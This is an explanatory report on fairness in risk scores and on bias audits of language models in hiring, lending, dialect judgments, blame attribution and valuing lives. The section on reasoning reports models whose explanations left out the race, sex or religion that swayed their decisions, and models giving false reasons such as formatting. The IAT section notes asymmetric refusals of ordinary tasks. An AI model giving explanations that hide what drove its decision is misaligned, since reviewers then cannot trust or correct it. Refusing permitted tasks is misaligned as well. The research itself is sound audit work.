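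Recorded base rates could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the crime and the place. COMPAS's general score is especially vulnerable to this error because it predicts any new offence, including drug offences. The theorems still hold for recorded arrests, but they can't show how large the gap in error rates would be if the county could count actual crimes.

### Settling for nearly equal

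The theorems are strictest about exact equality, which few agencies need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the two groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values each differ by up to five percentage points. They found that many combinations of these rates are possible, even with base rates of 30% and 50%. Kleinberg and his co-authors had proved that a score which nearly meets their conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions, but the 2023 results show that this requirement is fairly loose.

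Keeping every gap between groups small may mean detecting far fewer reoffenders. In the worked example, the designers could flag only the 200 riskiest people in group A and the 150 riskiest in group B. If 150 and 105 of those flags are correct, the predictive values are 75% and 70%, the score detects 30% and 35% of reoffenders, and the false positive rates are 10% and 6.4%. Every gap is within five percentage points. But the score detects 255 reoffenders instead of 560, and people in group A who will not reoffend are still over one and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Gaps in percentage points are easy to keep small when the score flags few people from any group.

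Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for near-equal selections. In American employment data, they found one for every number of people the program had to select. They found none in data from Ukraine's German-language exams, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. The program used the actual outcome of every case, so its results can show that a fair selection existed but not that a model could have found it in advance.

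Rodolfa and co-authors, whose work Bell and colleagues describe, looked for models that made false negative rates more equal across groups without lowering predictive value, and found them in four public policy problems. This is consistent with the theorems because the researchers let false positive rates differ. Their results suggest that an agency that adopts the first accurate model it builds may be accepting a gap in false negative rates that it could have avoided.

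*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes another way around the problem, which is to require calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. However, a designer can meet such requirements by making the scores less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for Black defendants in Broward County, merged low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger blocks, and gave everyone in a block its average score. The scores stayed calibrated, and the false positive rate eventually fell to the level for White defendants. But the chance that a random reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender fell from 76% to 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

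### What the theorems excuse

Unequal error rates alone don't prove that a company was prejudiced or careless in designing its score. Even the most careful designer would get them if base rates differed between groups and predictions were imperfect.

Better prediction shrinks the gap, however, so the theorems don't justify using a weak score. If the score in the worked example detected 90% of reoffenders and 90% of its flags were correct, the two groups' false positive rates would be 10% and 4.3%, instead of 30% and 12.9%. COMPAS classified only about 65% of Broward defendants correctly. The theorems also don't justify a badly chosen target or skewed records, which a designer can often improve.

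They also leave open which measure should take priority, and that depends largely on what happens to the people who are flagged. When a flag can put someone in jail, there is a strong case for prioritising false positives. When a school uses a score to offer tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, the pupils it harms are mostly those it overlooks, so false negatives matter more. An agency can also change what it does with the people it flags. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a 20% risk of violence doesn't oblige a court to detain anyone. If the court offered support instead, wrong flags would do much less harm.

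Replacing an algorithm with a judge doesn't avoid the conflict, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers any method of estimating risk. Judges rarely write down a probability for each defendant, so their errors are harder to count.

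## Do language models favour job and loan applicants of some races or of one sex?

Most language models released since 2024 treat Black and White job applicants about equally or slightly favour Black applicants, and most slightly favour women. Some audits found that older systems favoured White applicants or men. The gaps are usually a few percentage points or less, and the same model can favour different groups in different tests.

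Experiments on human employers provide a baseline for comparison with language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively White names had a callback rate of about 9.7%, which was 50% higher than the 6.5% for those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a callback rate 1.6 percentage points higher for White names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises both experiments and repeats the second with language models in place of employers.

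### Fourteen models in the employer's place

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one candidate at a time. In a second test, they used 48,048 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman.

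| Model | Released | Ahead by race (points) | Ahead by sex (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Black, 0.37 (weak) | No clear gap |
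| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | Black, 0.40 (weak) | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 (weak) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

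The gaps marked "weak" are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing so many models. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, a formal version of the coin-toss reasoning in the earlier example of a paired audit. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. The test statistic is

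χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. If the model had no real preference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty and would almost never reach 186. The callback gap is the difference of 510 pairs divided by 24,024, or 2.12%.

Changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, more than for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes split almost evenly between the races (871 and 904), giving a χ² of only about 0.6. The researchers set every model to give its most probable answer, so random variation between runs should explain little of this. GPT-5.4-mini apparently reacts to particular names without favouring either race overall, though a name is still a bad reason to reject an applicant.

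GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, rejecting about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with White names. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so a gap of a few percentage points changed an applicant's chances far more, proportionally. The results for GPT-oss-120b deserve less weight than the others because it accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, even though the résumés were much the same.

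Gao and colleagues suggest that early models learned a preference for White names from their pretraining text, that post-training then overcorrected later models, and that developers have since brought models closer to neutrality. OpenAI's three commercial models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The study also includes only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training, which would test the idea directly.

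### Why the studies disagree

A model's age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 has favoured different groups in different audits. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They then asked eight models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 favoured these groups about as much as the average model did.

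Gaebler and colleagues then tried to eliminate the pattern in GPT-3.5 by rewording the prompt, telling the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, removing the interviews, and replacing the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted after each change. A later version of the study covered 11 models and found a pattern in the same direction, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

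A third audit of GPT-3.5 found that it favoured women but penalised Black men. In the experiment, described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men with the same qualifications, White women 0.22 points above them, and Black men 0.30 points below them. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, these small differences would raise the chance of an interview by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for White women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men. The other four models showed broadly the same pattern.

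An audit that compared applicants only by race would have missed most of these differences. With equal numbers of men and women, the average Black applicant would score less than 0.1 points below the average White applicant, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. The race gaps that Gao and colleagues report also combine men and women, so they could hide a similar split.

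These three audits used different jobs, application materials, names and rating scales, and may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times. The results can't show which of these differences mattered, but they do show that no single audit supports a conclusion as general as "GPT-3.5 favours White men".

Ranking applicants against each other can produce a much stronger pattern than judging them one at a time. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their 2024 study of three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. They added different names to 554 résumés, ranked the résumés by similarity to each job description and selected the top 10%. In 27 tests covering nine occupations, the models favoured White-associated names 85.1% of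 the time and Black-associated names 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

Those percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so they show how consistent the preference was but not how large. In a ranking, copies of the same résumé under different names compete for the same places, and a tiny difference in similarity can decide which copy gets one. A model that answers yes or no to each résumé separately will often give both copies the same answer. Post-training that teaches a chatbot to give balanced answers may also have little effect on a model that only measures similarity. Some of the preference may have been for familiar names, because Wilson and Caliskan imitated the American population by using White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names.

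The wording of the prompt can matter too. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) first confirmed that three current models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, then tested whether weaker candidates, casual prompts and talk of "culture fit" would provoke bias. The effects of race and sex stayed very small. One model, whose weights are public, reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status, and a modest preference for applicants who seemed more experienced appeared when the prompt was casual.

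In much of the wider literature, it is hard to tell whether studies really disagree or differ only by chance. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed fairness studies of hiring tools in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Without that estimate, an employer who reads that a tool has a gap of two points can't tell whether a repeat of the test might show no gap.

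### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Arcuschin and colleagues tested how well people can catch bias by reading a model's explanation of each decision. They had seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, act as a recruiter for a software job, a loan officer and a university admissions officer. Each model wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

The researchers automated the search for biases. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggested attributes that might affect the decision, then wrote two versions of many applications to test each attribute. The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether the attribute changed the decisions. Where the decision differed within a pair, another model checked whether the reasoning gave the attribute as a reason. The researchers excluded attributes that were given as a reason more than 30%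 of the time, because an auditor could have found them by reading the reasoning.

They also tested the method on a model they had secretly instructed to favour or penalise certain traits. The method detected 85% of these biases and got the direction right every time.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without giving sex as a reason, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations without giving race as a reason. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, whereas Karvonen and Marks had found gaps of 6 to 12 points with the same résumés.

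The loan results were in the same direction. Five models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often than other applicants. In admissions, four models favoured minority applicants by 2.6 to 5.8 points. None of the unmentioned gaps by race or sex, in any of the tasks, favoured White applicants or men. Several of these tests signalled the same attribute in different ways, so their results are not independent confirmations.

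The explanations often sounded reasonable. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as an acceptable risk in the other. A loan manager who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to be suspicious.

Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases, partly because its responses mentioned race and sex so often. One attribute related to race came up in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. In admissions, Grok's responses sometimes counted an applicant's background as a benefit to diversity, while in loan decisions they described such facts as irrelevant. These mentions give an auditor more to read, but a fact can influence a model's decision even when the response describes it as irrelevant.

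The search also found attributes that a test of names would miss. Two Gemma 3 models that favoured minority applicants in admissions were 3.3 to 4.8 points more likely to approve loans for people who wrote in fluent or formal English. An immigrant could therefore benefit from their name but be disadvantaged by their writing style, and neither effect would be visible in a single average for "minority applicants".

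### Whether models pick the better applicant

Equal treatment is of little use to an employer if a model can't recognise the better candidate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better. They started with a résumé that met all the requirements of a real job advertisement, then added preferred qualifications or removed required ones, so that the better candidate had everything the other had and more. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

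When two candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% to 50%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose correctly 98% or 99% of the time. For most models, over four fifths of the errors came from failing to choose a candidate rather than choosing the weaker one. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used real résumés posted on Reddit.

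The researchers also gave the models equally qualified candidates who differed in race or sex. The right answer was to decline to choose, but many models chose anyway and sometimes gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the résumés had nearly the same format. When the researchers forced a choice, the models generally selected White men least often. GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates, and the gaps shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

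When one candidate was clearly better, however, the models overrated weaker candidates of each race and sex at similar rates, so the preference seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. Castleman and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove bias may have led models to put demographic signals above qualifications, but this result gives that idea little support. A tie-breaker can still matter a great deal when hundreds of similar people apply for one job.

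### Judging gaps in both directions

Kline, Rose and Walters found that large employers favoured White names by 1.6 points. GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by the same amount. If the first gap is unfair to applicants who lost an interview because of their name, so is the second. American employment law also forbids race and sex discrimination against any applicant, including White applicants and men.

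The audits give little reason to think that the newer models' preference for Black applicants correctly offsets discrimination elsewhere. It could do so in principle, because a Black applicant may have overcome more obstacles than a white applicant with the same résumé, and so may be the better candidate. The college that uses race to correct for biased recommendation letters relies on similar reasoning, but its algorithm learns from how earlier pupils did. The models in these audits had no record of how earlier hires performed, and the researchers had invented most of the résumés. The size of the preference also varies between developers, and between models from the same developer, for reasons unconnected with applicants' disadvantages. Llama 3.1 8B favours Black names by 3 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B has no clear gap.

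An employer who wants to make such a correction could at least choose its size and defend it openly. A preference is hard to defend, whichever group it helps, if nobody chose it and the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

### What the law requires

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a supplier of hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let claims of *disparate impact* proceed, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others.

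Workday responded to the court's June ruling by saying that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That would be a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but it is weaker against a charge of disparate impact because a qualification or a gap in employment can act as a proxy for such traits.

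In September 2026 the job seekers asked the court to let them sue on behalf of all similar applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three different features, which each customer switches on and configures for itself, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the group. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

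The published audits can't settle the case because they tested general language models, not Workday's features. One of those features compares a résumé with a job advertisement, which is closer to Wilson and Caliskan's ranking task than to asking a chatbot a yes-or-no question. A paired audit of Workday's features, with each customer's settings, would be far better evidence.

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor must calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and the result must be public. Federal regulators have traditionally treated a ratio of 80% or less as a warning sign. The employers in the 2004 study had a ratio of about 67%, well below that threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio for race was about 98%, well above it, although its preference was statistically significant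 by McNemar's test. Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, which puts its ratio just below the threshold.

An impact ratio can also mislead because it compares whoever applies. When Gaebler and colleagues calculated ratios for the real Texas applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants seemed to be selected more often if only a rating of 5 counted as selection, but White applicants were selected more often if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and neither could show whether the model was biased or the groups differed in experience. A paired audit can separate those explanations, but the city doesn't require one.

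The law also doesn't require an employer to change anything if the audit finds a gap. Employers largely decide whether the law covers them, and Wilson and Caliskan criticise an exemption for firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day. Mills also reports that, since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

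The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which will oblige suppliers to assess it before sale and monitor it afterwards. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to recruitment software. Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law.

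## Do accent, dialect and unstated stereotypes change how models judge people?

Language models react to how people write and speak as well as to what they say. When researchers give a model the same content in two dialects, it describes the two speakers differently, and in some experiments it also assigns them different jobs or verdicts. How often this affects more realistic decisions is less clear, because hiring audits mostly vary names and tend to find small gaps in favour of Black applicants and women.

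### What a model states and what it associates

A model trained to avoid offence will probably give an acceptable answer if a researcher asks whether it is biased against women in science. Researchers can instead set a task that only hints at the group and record what the model associates with that group.

The two methods can give opposite results. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons". The model tended to pair women with nurses and men with surgeons, but it labelled such sentences as wrong when asked to judge them. Post-training may explain the conflict, because raters can easily spot and penalise a sexist answer to a direct question, while a single stereotyped sentence about nurses looks harmless.

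Psychologists make a similar distinction between explicit attitudes, which people report, and implicit ones, which show up in fast, automatic reactions. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for models, "implicit" mostly describes the method of testing. The term doesn't imply that a model has an unconscious mind.

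Newer models still make such associations. Giskard, an AI security company, found harmful ones in all 23 models it tested across ten languages, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026).

### The same content in another dialect

Much of the work on dialect follows an experiment by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They gave models sentences with the same meaning in African American English and in Standard American English, and had them supply adjectives for the speaker. The adjectives were more negative for speakers of African American English. The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials, although the prompts did not mention race.

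Comparing only African American English with the standard variety makes it hard to tell whether a model is penalising race or any low-status way of writing, because the two dialects differ both in who speaks them and in prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, of Dalhousie University in Canada, added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Both are spoken mainly by Black people, but Nigerian Standard English has much more prestige. A model that reacted only to race should rate both low, while one that reacted only to prestige should rate only Pidgin low.

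Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the test, in which researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences that had the same meaning in all four varieties. They gave the sentences to ten models with public weights and asked about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how heavily each model relied on traits such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable". From more than half a million scores, the researchers found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

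Orji argues that only the dialect can explain these differences, because the meaning is the same. But some dialects are much rarer than others in training text, so a model might partly be reacting to unfamiliar spelling and grammar. This would affect the writer in the same way but might need a different remedy.

German dialects have a similar effect. According to a summary by Oldenhof and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found that models linked dialect speakers to traits such as being uneducated or careless, and that these associations affected simulated hiring decisions. The stereotypes were stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples, so leaving a group unnamed doesn't always reveal more bias than naming it.

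Accent can matter in the same way for models that take recorded speech as input. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on several open-ended tasks, using speakers with different first languages. Its accent bias score measures how much the models' answers differ between accents, not which accent they favour. In a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models most affected by accent in the first set were generally the most affected in the second as well.

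### Knowledge or prejudice?

An association can also be accurate. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that developed in cities among young people with family backgrounds in Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles. Its borrowed words include *doekoe* ("money"), from the Surinamese language Sranan. Anyone who knows where these words come from will connect them with migrants.

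Oldenhof and colleagues compared people and models on this association. Their 83 Dutch participants took an *implicit association test*, in which they sorted words and names as fast as possible with two keys. In some rounds, Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira, and in others with names such as Martijn and Laura. People sort faster when they associate the things that share a key. Scores can range from −2 to 2, and the average was 0.99, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and migrants.

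The models took a different test because their reaction times would mean little. Each prompt gave a model one name of each kind and a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words, and asked it to assign every word to one of the names. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.67, but Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. With equal numbers of words from each variety, a score of 0.87 means about 94% of the words went to the stereotypical name.

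The test forces a choice, so these scores measure how consistent the association is, not how strong it is. A model that rates *doekoe* as only slightly more likely to go with Mohamed than with Martijn may choose Mohamed every time. Two of the most capable models in the study also have the highest scores, which may simply reflect better knowledge of Straattaal.

Knowledge of a stereotype and prejudice need separate tests, because people can make the same association but have quite different opinions of the speakers. Among the human participants, those who used Straattaal themselves associated it with migrants about as strongly as others did, but rated it about 21 points more favourably on a 100-point scale.

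The researchers also gave the models the rating task, asking them directly how positive or negative each variety is and what class, age and sex its speakers are. Most models gave stereotyped ratings much like those of the human participants, who had rated Straattaal 44 points less favourably than standard Dutch. These ratings are better evidence of prejudice than the word test results, though they may reflect what a model has learned about Dutch people's opinions rather than how it would judge a speaker.

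### Extra reasoning for unexpected pairings

In a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2026, Lee and Lai looked for stereotypes in how much work five reasoning models do before they answer. These models write out intermediate steps first. Lee and Lai counted the tokens, or fragments of words, in those steps and used the count in place of a person's reaction time.

In one test, researchers gave the model a list of men's and women's names and words for career and family. They told it either to group men with career and women with family or to do the reverse, then asked where a name such as "Steve" belonged. Both versions are equally easy, since the model only has to follow the rule. The researchers ran ten such tests, each with 20 wordings.

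OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was clear in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight, and gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B mostly followed the same pattern. The effect also appeared in every model when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so at least part of it seems to come from unusual pairings in general, not only those about people.

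Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and sex, using more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype. The initials "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, so it often identified the experiment as an implicit association test, but the researchers found that this didn't explain the pattern. Claude refused 21% of the tasks, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype.

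o3-mini refused 6% of the tasks, and 85% of those refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. Nearly all refusals across the models were in the race tests, where going against the stereotype meant putting Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones. Lee and Lai read o3-mini's refusals as resistance to counter-stereotypical content. Another possibility is that its training made it more reluctant to call White names unpleasant than Black ones, which would be a double standard of a different kind.

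The experiment shows that the models learned the associations and that post-training did not remove them. It doesn't show that the associations affect the final answer, and nobody in these tests gets a worse outcome because a model used more tokens. Longer reasoning may weaken the associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning reduced bias in association tests by up to 91% in some settings, although the effect varied between models and kinds of bias. The models in the Straattaal study ran with little or no reasoning, so their scores might have been lower with more reasoning.

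### Blaming men more than women

Models can also apply different standards to the same behaviour. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly and asks for advice. In one, a beekeeper spends money meant for winter sugar supplies on something else and expects their partner to accept it. Each conflict has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

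The researchers gave both versions to ten models. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, then scored all the replies, including its own, from 0 to 100 on measures such as harsh wording, sympathy and how fully they blamed the narrator. The table shows the average blame scores for five of the models.

| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 68 | 78 | 76 |
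| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 | 67 | 61 | 51 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 77 | 39 | 71 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85 | 61 | 71 | 66 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 96 | 88 | 84 | 83 |

All ten models blamed men more than women. The average gap was 23 points in conflicts between couples and 6 points in public ones, such as disputes at work. Replies to women were also more sympathetic. The pattern probably doesn't come from Gemini's scoring alone, because when GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the gap was in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three human annotators, who did not know the narrator's sex, agreed with the scoring model roughly four fifths of the time on which reply was harsher or more sympathetic.

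The larger gap could arise because the models are harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The couples' conflicts can't separate these causes, because changing the narrator's sex also changes the partner's, so a man who wrongs his girlfriend becomes a woman who wrongs her boyfriend. Only the public conflicts change the narrator's sex alone.

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes. The study rewrote 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are at fault, giving each one all four combinations of male and female narrator and opponent. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds that a model would blame the narrator by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the opponent a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one dispute,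 a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. GPT-5 mini sided with him when the partner was a boyfriend and blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

Those multiples make the effect sound larger than it was in practice. If a model has a 1% chance of blaming the narrator of a dispute, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to only about 8.5%. Changing one person's sex altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman. After subtracting the changes that favoured the man, the net shift in the woman's favour was 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons.

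Physical danger may justify stronger warnings about men in GAMA-Bench, but it can't explain why the replies blamed men more than women for reading a partner's messages. If a man who mistreats a woman is more dangerous on average, a stronger warning is reasonable, and the gap in how serious the replies made the risk sound was largest for minor violence. But the gap in blame was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26.

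### Whether an association predicts harm

The best evidence that association tests matter comes from studies that also measure decisions. Bai and colleagues, who devised the word test used in the Straattaal study, found that models' answers on it correlated with their bias in decision-making tasks, according to Lee and Lai. Similarly, in the dialect experiments by Hofmann and Bui, the models that linked a dialect with bad traits also made less favourable decisions about its speakers. Dialect is also hard to hide, because it can appear in every message a person writes. A reviewer who reads the model's explanation may see only a complaint about "professionalism".

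However, models often associate a group with a stereotype without treating its members worse. The test suite GenderBench found that models commonly give characters traits stereotyped for their sex, but treat women as well as or better than men in direct comparisons. A stereotype can also help a group in one setting and harm it in another. If a model associates women with vulnerability, it may take their side in a dispute but pass them over for a dangerous job. An employer can't tell from an association score alone which group its software will favour, or by how much.

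The kind of task probably explains part of the disagreement. A model that has to describe a stranger from one sentence has little to use except associations, whereas a résumé gives it qualifications and experience. The accent results fit this explanation, since bias was about four times as high in advice as in reviews of job candidates. If so, association tests are a better guide to bias in open-ended advice than to bias in decisions based on a detailed file.

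But a detailed file doesn't remove the effect of writing style. The two Gemma models still favoured loan applicants with fluent or formal English. To detect this effect, a lender would need to submit the same application in different dialects as well as under different names.

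## Do language models value some lives above others?

When researchers make language models choose whose lives to save, many consistently prefer some nationalities, religions and races to others. The best-known result is that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the differences shrink or disappear when researchers reword the question, allow a neutral answer or let the model reason first. There is also little evidence that such ratios predict real decisions.

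### From single choices to exchange rates

The figure for GPT-4o comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The researchers gave a model two short descriptions of events, such as certain numbers of people from two countries surviving a terminal illness. They asked which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In this forced-choice format, the model cannot answer that the options are equal. They repeated each question, usually ten times, swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose each one.

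Next they gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome over others. A model's answers can vary, so each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the function that converts a distance on the normal (bell) curve into a probability. Equal averages give 50%. If the bottom of the fraction is 1, a difference of 0.5 gives 69%. A fitting procedure finds the averages and spreads that best match the recorded choices.

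For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

In the fitted curve, N is the number of lives, b is the utility of one life, and the slope, a, measures how much utility rises as N increases. Every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility. The researchers left out any group whose utilities did not fit the curve closely. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as one life in the other.

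GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The model valued one Nigerian life as much as roughly 20 American lives, according to Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer who later repeated the experiment on newer models. When the same method was applied to religion, the model valued one atheist's life as much as about ten Christian lives.

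These choices were largely consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The models' rankings also stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of software code. The researchers concluded that large models have real value systems and described the unequal exchange rates as "deeply ingrained biases".

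### How a small gap becomes a large ratio

An exchange rate depends on both the slope of the curves and the gap between the groups. Suppose the curves for two invented countries have the same slope, a, and one life in country A has a utility 0.5 higher than one life in country B. One A life then equals e^(0.5/a) B lives.

| Slope (a) | Utility added by saving ten times as many people | B lives equal to one A life |
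|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.6 |
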